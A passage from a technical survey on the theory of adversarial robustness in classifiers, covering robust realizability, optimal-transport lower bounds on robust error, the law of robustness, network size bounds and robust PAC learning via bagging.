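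Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among images at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network predicted the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at that radius predicted it for none. These percentages come from few images, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts at 0.3 met the 70% threshold. The radii are also large for MNIST, since at 0.5 an adversary can turn any image uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues cite similar effects on colour photographs at smaller radii, including a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain print.

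A dataset can satisfy robust realizability even though its perturbation sets cross the true boundaries between classes. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might never contain the altered images, as Tramèr and colleagues observe. The perturbation sets of examples with different labels can then be disjoint, and a classifier can have R_C = 0 while mislabelling many images that people can read.

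In a simplified version of a model from their paper, the first coordinate of each input is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true class. The second coordinate is 1 or −1. Outside the dataset it is almost unrelated to the class, but the way people collected the data makes it match the class in every example. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate has zero R_C at ℓ∞ radius 0.99, although changing the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true class.

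A better distance is hard to construct. Suppose a distance placed every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. A learner with one labelled example per class could then classify every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

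### Perturbation sets fitted to the data

Several proposals change the definition of robustness so that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the true label. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* replaces the requirement that predictions stay constant near an input with local equivariance, which means that predictions should change as the correct answer changes. Another approach keeps the label constant but lets the size of the perturbation set vary between inputs.

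Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, first ask when a single radius is safe. They start from the Bayes classifier, which outputs the more likely label at each input and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. Their margin rate Φ(r) is the probability that an input lies within r of this classifier's boundary. In the example with two intervals, Φ is zero up to r = 0.1 and equals 12.5% at r = 0.15. If Φ(r) is at most t, the Bayes classifier's robust error at radius r and the most robust classifier's ordinary error are each within t of the best possible. But for some distributions with perfectly separated classes, the most accurate and the most robust classifiers disagree on half of all inputs when the radius is just above the safe range.

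A radius small enough to keep the correct label fixed around every point may be too small for most of the data. Chowdhury and Urner give an example of four points in the plane, where (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0 and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The pair on the left is 0.2 apart, which limits a common radius to 0.1. The pair on the right is 1.1 apart and could have a radius of 0.55.

They therefore give each training example its own ball, with a radius equal to a fraction q of the distance to the nearest example with a different label. With q = 1/2, the four points get radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55. For q ≤ 1/2, the balls around two examples with different labels never overlap, because each radius is at most half the distance between the examples.

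The disjointness premise of robust realizability therefore holds on the sample by construction, and only the other two premises remain as conditions. But the perturbation sets now depend on the sample, so theorems that assume U is fixed in advance do not apply directly.

Chowdhury and Urner prove only limited guarantees. Their ideal adaptive loss depends on the unknown Bayes classifier, so a learner cannot compute it from the data. For the version based on training examples, they show that a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, reaches low error when trained on points sampled from the balls. The theorem assumes noise-free labels and bounds ordinary error, not robust error. Its sample size contains the factor 3^k k^(k/2) for inputs with k coordinates, which is about six billion at k = 10. They conjecture that other learners also stay accurate,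 and they argue further for locally adaptive robustness in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses regions that need not be balls. The region V(x) contains every point closer to x than to any input whose likelier label differs from that of x. Inputs where both labels are equally likely also count as having a different label. In the example with two intervals, V(0.4) extends right to 0.5, and V(0) extends right to 0.3. The threshold 0.5 labels all these regions correctly.

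In general, the classifier that labels each point with the closer class is robust on these regions and as accurate as the Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no other choice of regions can be strictly larger at every input without reducing accuracy, though another choice may be larger at some inputs and smaller at others.

They show that some standard methods approach this ideal as the sample size n grows. A nearest-neighbour vote does so exactly when the number of neighbours grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Ordinary accuracy requires only that this number grow without limit and more slowly than n. Robustness requires more neighbours because the vote has to be right at every point of a region. Some kernel classifiers, which weight training examples by their distance, also approach the ideal, but histogram classifiers can fail because they have no sensible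 way to label cells that never contain data.

These results hold in the limit of infinite data and don't establish how large a sample is enough. The regions depend on the unknown distribution, so Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could measure robustness on them only in a synthetic problem where they knew the distribution. They flipped 20% of the labels, which made 80% the best possible robust accuracy. A kernel classifier that met their conditions approached that accuracy, while one that violated them got worse as the regions grew.

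Both adaptive methods take the distance as given and extend each class to the points nearest to it. This prevents conflicts between examples, but it can still mislabel the altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues made. A digit altered from an 8 so that people read it as a 3 may still be closer to the original 8 than to any real 3, and both methods can then require the classifier to label it an 8.

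## When a robust classifier exists, and when the class contains one

Even if every input determines its label, robust realizability can fail because the perturbation sets of differently labeled inputs overlap, or because a robust classifier exists but H does not contain one. The first failure depends only on the distribution and the perturbation sets, and theorists can calculate exactly how much error it forces on every classifier. The second also depends on H, and for neural networks the available results are bounds for worst-case data or for noisy labels.

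### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart. They proved that an r-separated distribution has a robust classifier, after finding that the images in several standard datasets are separated by more than the usual perturbation radii require. The theorem covers any number of classes. For ε < r, the proof has four steps:

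1. For each class i, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of class i, divided by r. The classifier outputs the class with the smallest fᵢ(x).
2. If x belongs to class y, then f_y(x) = 0. For every other class j, separation gives fⱼ(x) ≥ 2.
3. Suppose the adversary moves x to z, a distance of at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each class changes by at most ε, so each fᵢ changes by at most ε/r.
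4. Therefore f_y(z) ≤ ε/r < 1, while fⱼ(z) ≥ 2 − ε/r > 1. The classifier outputs y at z.

In the earlier example, the negatives lie on [0, 0.4], the positives lie on [0.6, 1], and r = 0.1. On these data, the classifier from the proof is a threshold at 0.5. An adversary with ε = 0.08 can move the input 0.4 to 0.48, where the scaled distances are 0.8 to the negatives and 1.2 to the positives, so the classifier still outputs −1.

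Yang and colleagues state the theorem for ε = r, but at that radius the two quantities in step 4 can both equal 1. Suppose a negative example at 0 and a positive example at 2 each make up half of the data. Then r = 1, and an adversary with ε = 1 can move both examples to 1, so no classifier is robust on both. The theorem requires ε to be strictly less than r, or perturbation sets that exclude their boundary.

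Each fᵢ is also (1/r)-Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most 1/r times the distance between two inputs. A robust classifier for well-separated data can therefore use scores that change gradually. But the construction measures the distance to every input that can occur in a class, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier measures the distance to training examples. A learner does not know all the possible inputs, so the theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists but does not provide a way to learn it.

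Conversely, suppose the perturbation sets are balls of radius ε in some norm. If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, both of their balls contain the midpoint between them, so every classifier makes a robust error on at least one of the two inputs.

A single pair of inputs may have probability zero, so this does not yet show that the robust error is positive. But if two classes come strictly closer than 2ε, we can choose a small region A of one class and a small region B of the other, each with positive probability, such that every input in A is within 2ε of every input in B. Any classifier either makes a robust error on every input in A, or is robust on some input in A and therefore makes a robust error on every input in B. Its robust error is therefore at least the smaller of the two regions' probabilities.

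If the gap between the classes is exactly 2ε, whether a robust classifier exists depends on how much probability lies at the edges of the gap. In the example with two intervals, only the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 conflict at ε = 0.1, and together they have probability zero, so the threshold 0.5 still has zero robust error. The converse also requires that the adversary can move both inputs to their midpoint. If inputs must be whole numbers, an adversary with ε = 0.5 cannot move them, so 0 and 1 do not conflict even though they are 2ε apart.

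### Counting unavoidable errors

When some examples conflict, we can still calculate the lowest robust error any classifier achieves. Take five equally likely examples on a line, with positives at 0, 1 and 5, negatives at 1.5 and 9, and ε = 1.

| Input | Label | Perturbation set | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | [−1, 1] | 1.5 |
| 1 | +1 | [0, 2] | 1.5 |
| 5 | +1 | [4, 6] | none |
| 1.5 | −1 | [0.5, 2.5] | 0 and 1 |
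| 9 | −1 | [8, 10] | none |

Both conflicting pairs contain the example at 1.5. A classifier that outputs +1 below 7 and −1 from 7 upwards makes a robust error on that example and no other. Since 1 and 1.5 conflict, every classifier makes at least one robust error. The lowest possible robust error is therefore one in five, or 20%, although three of the five examples belong to a conflicting pair.

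The general rule uses matchings, which are sets of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. Every classifier makes at least one error in each pair, so the size of the largest matching is a lower bound on the number of errors. The upper bound comes from a set of examples that contains at least one member of every conflicting pair. The remaining examples have no conflicts, so some classifier is robust on all of them and makes errors only within the set. The size of the smallest such set is the lowest possible number of errors.

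With two labels, the lower and upper bounds are equal by the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, note that their main theorem essentially reduces to the König–Egerváry theorem when the set of inputs is finite. With three labels, the bounds can differ. If three examples with different labels all conflict with one another, the largest matching contains one pair, but every classifier makes at least two errors.

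A restricted class may do worse than the matching suggests. On the five examples, the thresholds from the earlier sections, which output +1 on the right, make at least two robust errors. The best of them outputs +1 on all five perturbation sets, so it gets both negative examples wrong.

### The optimal transport form

For continuous distributions, the matching problem becomes a problem of optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Imagine the negative inputs as a pile of sand of total weight 1, which we have to rearrange into the shape of the positive inputs. Moving sand a distance of at most 2ε is free. Moving it any further costs 1 per unit of weight, however far it goes. Let T be the lowest total cost. If the two labels are equally likely, then

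lowest robust error of any classifier = ½(1 − T).

The matched pairs correspond to the sand that can move without adding to T. With the two intervals and ε = 0.15, the negatives between 0.3 and 0.4 can move this way to between 0.6 and 0.7. They are a quarter of all the negatives, so T = 0.75 and the lowest robust error is 12.5%, the figure found earlier by pairing inputs directly.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this formula, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. The proof compares transport plans with classifiers in both directions:

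1. Let a classifier output +1 on a region A. It is robust on the positives whose whole ball lies inside A, and on the negatives more than ε away from A.
2. Any such positive and any such negative are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their midpoint would lie both inside and outside A. Every transport plan therefore has to pay for at least part of the sand. This shows that no classifier has robust error below ½(1 − T).
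3. For the other direction, a theorem by Volker Strassen states that T is the largest possible value of P₊(B) − P₋(B′). Here B ranges over closed sets, B′ contains all inputs within 2ε of B, and P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of positives and negatives.
4. Take such a set B and output +1 at every point within ε of it. All positives in B are then robustly correct, and only negatives in B′ can be wrong. The robust error is at most ½(1 − [P₊(B) − P₋(B′)]), which the best choice of B brings down to ½(1 − T).

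Bhagoji and colleagues' version also covers perturbation sets that are not balls, for which moving x to x′ has zero cost when U(x) and U(x′) intersect. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, some classifier attains the minimum robust error. So if H contains all measurable classifiers, an infimum of zero means that some classifier has zero robust error, and the two versions of robust realizability coincide. With equally likely labels, the assumption holds for this H exactly when T = 1, meaning that no transport plan moves any mass at zero cost.

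At the other extreme, T = 0 and no classifier does better than guessing. Pydi and Jog show that this happens exactly when one class can be rearranged into the other without moving anything more than 2ε. In the example with two intervals, shifting every negative right by 0.6 does this, so guessing becomes optimal at ε = 0.3.

More familiar measures of distance between distributions give weaker results. If W is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one class's distribution into the other's, Pydi and Jog's bound implies that the robust error is at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). For the two intervals, W = 0.6, so at ε = 0.3 this bound is zero, while the true minimum robust error is 50%.

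### Two Gaussian classes

Some distributions are not separated at any radius. Suppose the two labels are equally likely and the inputs with label y follow a Gaussian distribution centred at yμ, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and standard deviation σ = 1 in every direction. The adversary can move an input by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. Bhagoji and colleagues find the lowest robust error for such problems by matching a classifier with an attack.

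The classifier outputs the sign of μ·x. An example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is misclassified, follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The classifier makes a robust error when this distance is at most ε. This happens with probability Q(2 − ε), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

The attack shifts every positive example by ε in the direction from the positive centre to the negative centre, and every negative example by ε in the opposite direction. The shifted examples follow two Gaussians whose centres are each 2 − ε from the origin. The best classifier for these Gaussians has error Q(2 − ε), so no classifier has lower error under attack than the sign of μ·x.

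| ε | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

Neither standard nor robust realizability holds here for any H, because both labels can occur at every input. Moving the centres apart reduces the error, but never to zero. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and ε = 1, the lowest robust error is Q(4), about 0.003%, so most samples of 1,000 examples would be consistent with the assumption.

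Halfspaces are optimal for these distributions, so restricting H to them does not raise the lowest achievable error. The best halfspace may still depend on the radius. For example, let μ = (2, 0.5), keep σ = 1, and let the adversary change each coordinate by at most 0.5.

| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| (1, 0) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The weights (2, 0.5) give the lowest ordinary error. But the adversary can cancel the entire difference between the classes in the second coordinate, so the most robust classifier ignores that coordinate. Bhagoji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

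Tsipras and colleagues had earlier argued that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be inevitable. Their example also uses Gaussian coordinates, plus one coordinate that equals the label except for occasional flips. Yang and colleagues object that this distribution is not r-separated, and that the argument applies only when ε is at least the distance between the class means in each Gaussian coordinate. The example therefore shows that accuracy and robustness conflict on some distributions, but not that they conflict on r-separated ones.

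### Robust classifiers outside a simple class

On separated data, the hypothesis class H can instead be the source of the conflict. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs problems in which a simple classifier is accurate and a complex one is robust, but no simple classifier is robust.

In the first construction, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each of k coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.5. With k = 100,000, the sum of the coordinates has mean 2,000y and standard deviation of about 316, so its sign almost always gives the right label. The adversary can shift the sum by up to 50,000, which is enough to reverse its sign on nearly every input.

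Rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them up undoes any change smaller than 1, so the rounded vote is as accurate under attack as without it. No classifier of the form sign(w·x) can match this:

- By the margin condition for halfspaces, it is robust at (x, y) only when y(w·x) exceeds half the sum of the absolute weights.
- Dividing y(w·x) by that sum gives a number between −1 and 1 whose mean is at most 0.02.
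- By Markov's inequality, such a number exceeds 0.5 with probability at most 1.02/1.5, or 68%.

Every such classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 32%. Nakkiran also proves a trade-off for those with weights of 0 and 1, where using more coordinates lowers the ordinary error but increases the adversary's influence on the sum. The rounded vote avoids this trade-off, so in this problem the trade-off comes from the class rather than the data.

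The rounded vote does not make this distribution exactly robustly realizable, because in rare cases most coordinates disagree with y. Rounding is also a very small addition to a linear classifier. Nakkiran's second construction has neither limitation. Let z be a random string of k bits, let g map each such string to a bit, and let the label be g(z). The input consists of z and one extra coordinate, which equals ε if g(z) = 1 and 0 otherwise.

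A classifier that reads only the extra coordinate has zero ordinary error. An adversary with radius ε can set that coordinate to either value, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from the remaining coordinates. This is possible for ε below 1/2 because rounding recovers z exactly, so some classifier has zero robust error. But g can be so hard to compute that any classifier running in less than exponential time has a robust error close to 1/2. Robust realizability then holds for the class of all functions but fails for every class of fast classifiers.

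A randomly chosen g has the required difficulty, but Nakkiran grants that such a distribution is unlikely to occur in nature. The constructions prove that classifiers can lack robustness solely because they are too simple, but do not establish that this is why image classifiers lack it.

### How large a network has to be

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to be robust on r-separated data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number of parameters depends on whether the network has to be robust only on a finite training set or also on new examples.

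| Requirement | Data | Enough parameters | Necessary in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust errors on n training examples | r-separated | about nk | about √(nk) |
| Low robust error on fresh examples | r-separated | exponential in k | exponential in k |
| Low robust error on fresh examples | r-separated, and a hyperplane separates the classes | exponential in k | exponential in k |
| Low robust error on fresh examples | r-separated, on a surface of dimension m | roughly exponential in m | exponential in m |

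k is the number of input coordinates. For a training set the size of MNIST, with n = 60,000 and k = 784, nk is about 47 million and √(nk) is about 7,000. The first row omits logarithmic factors, and its sufficient size applies to radii below r/2.

The third row is the paper's main result. Its data are so simple that a halfspace classifies them perfectly, and yet a robust network may have to be enormous. The proof uses a grid:

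1. Place a grid of points with spacing of at least 2r in the first k − 1 coordinates. Each coordinate takes K values, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down, so the grid has K^(k−1) points.
2. Give each grid point any label. Set its last coordinate slightly above 1/2 if the label is +1 and slightly below 1/2 if it is −1.
3. The halfspace that tests whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2 has zero ordinary error. The spacing of the grid keeps the classes r-separated, however small the difference in the last coordinate is.
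4. The adversary can set the last coordinate of every point to exactly 1/2. A robust classifier then has to know the label of each grid point from its position alone.
5. The labels were arbitrary, so a class that contains a robust classifier for every labelling shatters the K^(k−1) flattened points.

For k = 10 and r = 0.1, the halfspaces that suffice for ordinary accuracy have VC dimension 11. A class that is robustly realizable for all the labellings has VC dimension at least 5⁹, or about two million. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, that number must grow exponentially with k. Li and colleagues use a counting argument to extend this from zero robust error to robust error below a small constant. Ignoring constant factors, their lower bound for k = 784 and r = 0.1 is about 10⁹¹ parameters.

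These bounds apply to the worst labelling of the grid, which is essentially random. If the labels followed a simple pattern, a small network could be robust. Li and colleagues prove a similar exponential bound, without requiring robustness, for r-separated data that need not be linearly separable. They acknowledge that this bound contradicts experience, since networks of ordinary size classify real images accurately. Real images evidently have structure that rules out the worst case for ordinary accuracy, but the theorems don't establish whether that structure also helps with robustness.

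Low dimension is one possible source of such structure. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses the 784 pixels of MNIST digits to about 10 numbers. Their bounds for data on a surface of dimension m are much smaller when m is far below k. However, these bounds assume that the adversary stays on the surface, while an ordinary ℓ∞ ball also contains points off it.

The paper conjectures that trained networks have low robust test accuracy because of their limited expressive power, not because of the training algorithms. The exponential gap between fitting a training set and being robust on fresh data is consistent with this. The conjecture still needs evidence that natural image classes resemble the grid, which the paper does not provide.

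### The law of robustness

A second line of work asks how many parameters a function needs to fit training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n examples with k input coordinates and numerical labels between −1 and 1. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and they make three assumptions:

- The function comes from a family with p parameters of at most polynomial size, and its outputs change smoothly with them.
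- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function of the input is close to its average with very high probability. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere have this property.
- The labels are noisy. The variance of the label given the input has a positive average, σ².

With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared error on the training data is at least τ below σ² then satisfies

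L ≥ (τ/σ)√(nk/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, L grows like √k, which is 28 for MNIST images. Keeping L constant takes about nk parameters.

The argument starts with one fixed L-Lipschitz function and random labels of −1 and +1. The function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it fits a typical label with probability about e^(−k/L²) and all n labels with probability about e^(−nk/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a finite collection of about e^p functions. Some function in the family can fit the labels only if p is at least about nk/L², which rearranges to the law.

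The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so placing a smooth bump at each training input, with height equal to its label, fits the data with a constant L. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(k + 1) numbers.

The law does not apply under robust realizability, because its third assumption, that labels are noisy, contradicts the premise that each input determines its label. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise the family could contain a smooth function with perfect accuracy, which would rule out any lower bound on the family's size. They believe versions of the law may hold without noise, but expect a proof to require analyzing how learning algorithms behave, not just which functions the family contains.

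The Lipschitz constant is also a stricter measure than robust error. The threshold classifier at 0.5 jumps from −1 to +1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet it is robust on the two intervals. Li and colleagues make the related objection that the law concerns training error and worst-case smoothness, while practitioners measure robust error on test data.

Bubeck and Sellke nonetheless compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they replace k with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a required 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at around 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained networks in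 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The choice of effective dimension changes these estimates by a factor of ten or more, so the rough agreement on MNIST is weak evidence for the law.

An earlier theorem that Bubeck and Sellke cite suits robust classification better because it involves no noise. If a class can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs, its VC dimension is at least of order nk. As with the grid, the class must fit all labellings, whereas robust realizability concerns only the one that occurs.

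Later work has relaxed most of the law's assumptions but kept the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removes the condition on the input distribution and, in a separate theorem, the condition on the parameters. Without the input condition, the bound on L loses the factor k and becomes proportional to √(n/p). *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs with weaker concentration, uneven mixtures, outputs with several components, and examples that depend on one another, again with noisy labels.

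Peter also describes a 2026 result for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues. It replaces L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is much closer to the margin that robustness requires. For a finite class of e^p classifiers with p ≥ n, a classifier that fits all n examples has an average distance of at most order p/(n√k). Keeping that distance constant as k grows therefore requires p of order n√k, compared with nk in the original law.

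Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer of a network. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay non-robust no matter how many parameters they have.

### Networks trained with the test images

Yang and colleagues tried to show directly that standard networks can represent robust classifiers for image datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. In an appendix, they trained what they call proof-of-concept networks on both the training and test images. They used robust self-training without unlabelled data, which minimizes the loss on the original images plus a multiple of the worst loss found near each image.

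| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack without access to test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 98.48% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.90% | 51.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 100.00% | 99.99% | 41.75% |

The last column comes from the paper's main experiments, which used the same architectures and method with some different settings. On CIFAR-10, access to the test images raised accuracy under attack from 42% to almost 100%.

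The networks show that these architectures can be almost perfectly robust on the images in the datasets, and that existing training methods can find suitable parameters when given those images. So even when a trained network has low robust test accuracy, another network of the same size may be robust on the test set. The measured accuracies are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because attacks can miss perturbations that cause errors.

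Yang and colleagues also take the proof-of-concept networks as support for the stronger claim that neural networks can implement a classifier that is robust on the whole distribution. This claim assumes that the datasets represent everything that can occur. The assumption matters because, by Li and colleagues' theorem on finite training sets, a network with about nk parameters can robustly fit any n separated examples, even if their labels are arbitrary. A network can therefore succeed on a fixed set of images without learning a rule that extends to new ones. Testing the networks on fresh images from the same source would give evidence about the distribution, but the datasets contain no such images once the test set has been used for training.

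## How many examples suffice when the assumption holds

In ordinary PAC learning under realizability, a learner can output any classifier in H that fits enough examples. With an adversary, this rule can fail however many examples the learner has, even when H contains a classifier with zero robust error. A learner can avoid this failure by outputting a vote of several classifiers from H. Two preprints, from August and September 2026, prove that such a learner needs at most a constant times as many examples as ordinary learning in the worst case.

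### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser and colleagues prove the failure with a variant of the construction described earlier, in which each classifier outputs −1 only at its own private points, one in the perturbation set of each input it selects. For a learner that will see n examples, it works as follows:

1. Take 3n inputs with disjoint perturbation sets.
2. For every choice of n of these inputs, put one classifier in H that selects exactly those n.
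3. Let D be uniform over 2n of the 3n inputs, with every label +1.

One classifier in H has all its −1 points in the perturbation sets of the n inputs that never occur. Its robust error is zero, so robust realizability holds. The VC dimension is still at most 1, and every classifier in H still labels every unperturbed input correctly.

A proper learner must output a classifier that makes robust errors on n of the 3n inputs. It can avoid errors on the inputs in its sample, as RERM does, but it has no information about which of the other inputs occur under D. The sample contains at most n distinct inputs, so at least half of the unseen inputs occur under D. If the 2n inputs that occur under D are picked at random, an average of at least n/2 of the classifier's n errors fall on them, so the expected robust error is at least 1/4.

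For at least one choice of the 2n inputs, the learner's expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4. On that distribution, its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the expected error would be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4.

A learner with many more than n examples would eventually see all 2n inputs and find the robust classifier. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues build a single class from blocks of such inputs and classifiers, one for every n. Classifiers from one block output −1 at all the original inputs of the other blocks, so they are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1. For any proper learner and any sample size, some block has a distribution on which the learner fails. PAC learning requires a single sample size that works for all distributions, so no proper learner succeeds.

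An improper learner needs only one example to identify the block the data come from. It then outputs the majority vote of any three distinct classifiers from that block. No two of them output −1 at the same point in the block's perturbation sets, so the vote is +1 throughout these sets and has zero robust error. The vote lies outside H because every classifier from the block outputs −1 somewhere in these sets.

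### When proper learning still works

RERM fails on this class because the patterns of robust errors can be far more complex than the class itself. The basic construction has a classifier for every subset of the inputs, and Montasser and colleagues show that for any subset of the examples, some classifier makes robust errors on exactly that subset. When the VC dimension of the error patterns is finite, RERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to that dimension. Halfspaces under the usual norm balls meet this condition, so proper learning works for them.

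Proper learning also works when every perturbation set is finite. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites a result by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that RERM needs about d log K/α examples if each set contains at most K points. For an 8-bit MNIST image at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, each of the 784 pixels can take up to 51 values, so K can be as large as 51⁷⁸⁴ and log K as large as about 3,100. The construction above implies that some proper learning problems require a factor of log K.

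Proper learners can fail even with tolerance, meaning that they compete only with classifiers that are robust at a larger radius. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2025 result that shows this for classes of VC dimension 1. Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 whether proper learning fails for the neural networks that people train in practice.

### Binomial bagging

A vote of three works in the example because its classifiers never err at the same point. For a general class, the learner has to produce classifiers whose errors rarely coincide. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains a model repeatedly on random resamples of the data and combines the predictions. Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse a version called binomial bagging:

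1. For each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the sample, including the empty one, run RERM on the subset.
2. At each point z, output the label that at least half of the resulting classifiers give, with a fixed rule for ties.

This is the same as keeping each example with probability 1/2, running RERM on what remains, and taking the exact majority over all possible outcomes. The number of examples kept follows a binomial distribution.

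The proof counts leave-one-out errors. Given n examples on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors, let q be the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust error when trained on the other n − 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d, however large n is.

For each of the q errors, fix one point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote trained without example i mislabels. The rest of the proof concerns only these q points.

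**Many subsets produce many errors.** Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit example i. The vote over these subsets is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of them, and hence at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets, produce a classifier that is wrong there. So a classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points, averaged over all subsets.

Let p be the fraction of subsets whose classifier is wrong at q/5 or more of the points. No classifier is wrong at more than q points, so the average number of errors is at most pq + (1 − p)q/5. This can reach q/4 only if p ≥ 1/16.

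**A single pattern of errors cannot come from many subsets.** For q > d ≥ 1, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of ways in which classifiers from a class of VC dimension d can label q points to (eq/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. The 2ⁿ/16 or more subsets found in the previous step therefore share at most this many error patterns. At least one pattern, with q/5 or more errors, comes from at least

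2ⁿ / (16(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

Robust realizability guarantees that H contains a classifier with no robust errors on the sample, so RERM returns a classifier with no robust errors on any subset it is given. If the subset contains example i, that classifier is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. A subset whose classifier is wrong at zᵢ must therefore omit example i. All subsets with the same error pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, so at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets share a pattern.

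Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q is large enough. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,600. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it fails for every q ≥ 60d, which proves the bound. If d = 0, all classifiers in H are identical and q = 0.

A fresh test example is statistically no different from the n training examples, so it can be treated as the omitted example in a sample of n + 1. The expected robust error of the vote is therefore at most 60d/(n + 1). For the class on which proper learners fail, with d = 1 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 6%, while every proper learner has an expected robust error of at least 25% on some distribution.

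The calculation does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets. The adversary can fool a single classifier with any point of U(x) that the classifier gets wrong, and different classifiers may be wrong at different points. But to make a majority vote err, the adversary has to find one point that at least half of the classifiers get wrong. The proof can then fix that point and apply ordinary VC theory to it.

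### From expected error to high confidence

PAC learning requires the error to be small with probability at least 1 − δ, which a small expected error does not guarantee by itself. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore train a separate vote on the first t examples for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, then take the majority of these votes. A 2023 argument by Aden-Ali and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust error of the separate votes is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

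The final majority can have at most twice this average error. Whenever it makes a robust error on an example, at least half of the separate votes mislabel the same perturbed input. Robust learning under robust realizability therefore needs only on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/α

examples, the same figure as ordinary learning under standard realizability. No bound that covers all perturbation sets can be lower by more than a constant factor, because one possible adversary leaves every input unchanged. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary figure in the agnostic setting.

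Running RERM on all subsets is impossible in practice, since 1,000 examples have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The learner can instead sample subsets at random, and for each value of t, about d* + log(n/δ) subsets are enough to keep the same guarantee up to a constant factor. The runs do not depend on one another, so they can happen in parallel.

### Returning from the vote to the class

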